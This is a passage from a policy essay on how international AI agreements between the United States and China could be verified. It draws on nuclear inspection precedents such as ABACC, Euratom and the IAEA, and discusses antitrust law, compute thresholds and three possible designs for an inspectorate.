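Private companies own most of the American data centres that Chinese inspectors would want to see, but this need not prevent an agreement. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private industry, and when Congress wrote it into American law, it provided for search warrants in case a company refused to let inspectors in. Congress could do the same for AI.

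*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international rules could focus on just five to ten of the biggest AI companies. The AI supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Many of its steps involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

However, the Chinese government has more control over its companies than the American government does. An American company can challenge an inspection in court and lobby Congress against the treaty, while a Chinese company is much less able to resist its government. Beijing might therefore fear that American courts would delay its inspectors, and Washington might fear that Chinese companies would hide whatever their government told them to.

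American and Chinese companies can also put data centres abroad, so an AI agreement would need the consent of every government hosting a large site. In 1987, the Western European governments hosting American missile bases likewise had to consent before Soviet inspectors could visit.

### Antitrust law

Companies could start inspecting each other without waiting for a treaty, but antitrust law limits what they can agree to do. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, neither promised to delay or withhold a model. If they instead agreed not to train larger models until each had inspected the other's data centres, a court could see that as two competitors agreeing to delay their products.

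The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who win a case can recover three times their losses. Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Copying ABACC's practice of sending each side's experts to the other's plants would add to the legal risk. An OpenAI engineer inspecting an Anthropic data centre might learn how much computing power Anthropic had set aside for its next model, and so roughly when it would be released. Even if the engineer told nobody, customers could later suspect that the two companies had used such visits to coordinate.

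Companies have several ways to reduce the risk:

- They can hire a neutral inspector who tells the other company only whether the site passed.
- They can ask Congress to make the inspections compulsory, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors.
- They can ask the government to supervise a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. American medical suppliers had an agreement of this kind during the Covid-19 pandemic.

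For companies, Euratom is a better model than ABACC because its inspectors are public officials who do not work for a competitor. Antitrust law would matter much less under a treaty between the United States and China, since the governments would set the limits and the companies would only be complying with them.

### Whether anyone else would believe the result

If the United States and China inspected and cleared each other, other countries would face the collusion problem that has followed ABACC, with much more at stake. On Gomes's figures, the two together have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Other governments could check very little for themselves.

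Other countries might accept the results of mutual inspection for some purposes, as most did with New START. They might do the same for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. But a dangerous model could cause harm far from the country that built it, so an agreement on general safety would concern everyone.

Other countries could also undermine a two-country deal. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The two would therefore need other states to accept limits, and those states would want to know that Washington and Beijing were complying. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

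Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants regional authorities to check AI hardware, under bodies such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and Mercosur, the trade bloc that includes Argentina and Brazil. He thinks it would be unfair for the rich countries of the North to do all the verifying. Brazil made much the same complaint about the NPT for thirty years.

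### Three possible designs

Most AI proposals that draw on nuclear institutions use the IAEA as their model. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and Belfield's plan also includes an IAEA for AI. ABACC and Euratom are much less prominent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the Quadripartite Agreement in its references, and Gomes's regional authorities would resemble regional inspectorates, but neither source sets out a plan for an AI version of ABACC.

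An American-Chinese agency on ABACC's pattern is therefore an extrapolation from the nuclear record, and so is an AI inspectorate on Euratom's. Either could also work under a worldwide body:

| Design | Who would inspect | Whom it could reassure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agency, like ABACC | Americans in China and Chinese in the United States | The two governments | A deadlock would leave nobody to decide |
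| Allied inspectorate, like Euratom | Officials of a common body, with powers over companies | The allies | China would regard it as self-inspection |
| Either of these, with a worldwide check | The same inspectors, plus international staff | Other governments as well | The leading states would have to let the international staff in |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to creating a bilateral agency, although it is meant to include every country. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but each country would also gather its own evidence and reach its own conclusions.

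The draft sets its limits on training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs when training a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

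Better algorithms would soon make these limits too loose. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. After three years, the work of 16 chips would need:

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 of a chip

Inspectors would then have to watch individual chips, which is hardly practical. The draft therefore also restricts research, which Argentina and Brazil never had to do for centrifuges. It relies on interviews and whistle-blowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people who could do that research.

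The draft is right to let each side draw its own conclusions. ABACC's joint office suits two friendly governments, but its Commission has no way to break a tie, and the United States and China would probably deadlock much sooner. A joint office could still keep the chip accounts, as ABACC keeps the uranium accounts, while each government judged the evidence for itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist and propose starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

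**An allied inspectorate.** The United States and its allies could give a common body the power to enter companies' data centres, demand records and impose penalties. Belfield suggests that access to advanced chips would be a strong incentive to join a system of AI rules. American enriched uranium gave Europe a similar incentive in the 1950s. Under Belfield's own proposal, the allies would go further and build the most advanced models jointly, leaving agreements with adversaries as the last step.

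The European Union already has part of an allied inspectorate. Under its AI Act, the European Commission supervises companies that offer the largest general-purpose models in Europe, as it supervises nuclear operators under the Euratom Treaty. Euratom's founders gave a common institution authority over their own companies, but the United States has no comparable tradition. Without the American companies, an allied inspectorate would miss most of the world's computing power.

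An allied inspectorate could make AI companies safer, but it would do little to persuade China that they were keeping to a limit. The Soviet Union objected in the 1960s that America's allies were inspecting one another, and Dong makes much the same complaint about American safety standards.

The Euratom compromise kept the regional inspectors and had the IAEA verify their work. A worldwide AI agency could verify inspections in the same way under either design. Belfield would have it monitor national regulatory systems, much as the IAEA audits national nuclear accounts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would first continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, then send inspectors when something looked wrong.

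One proposal would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. Governments have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally, and in AI the suspected state might well be the United States or China itself.

Getting the leading states to consent is the hardest part. As nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China let the IAEA inspect only the civil sites they offer, and they might well ask for the same privilege in AI. A worldwide agency could then inspect sites elsewhere, but not the data centres that most worried other countries.
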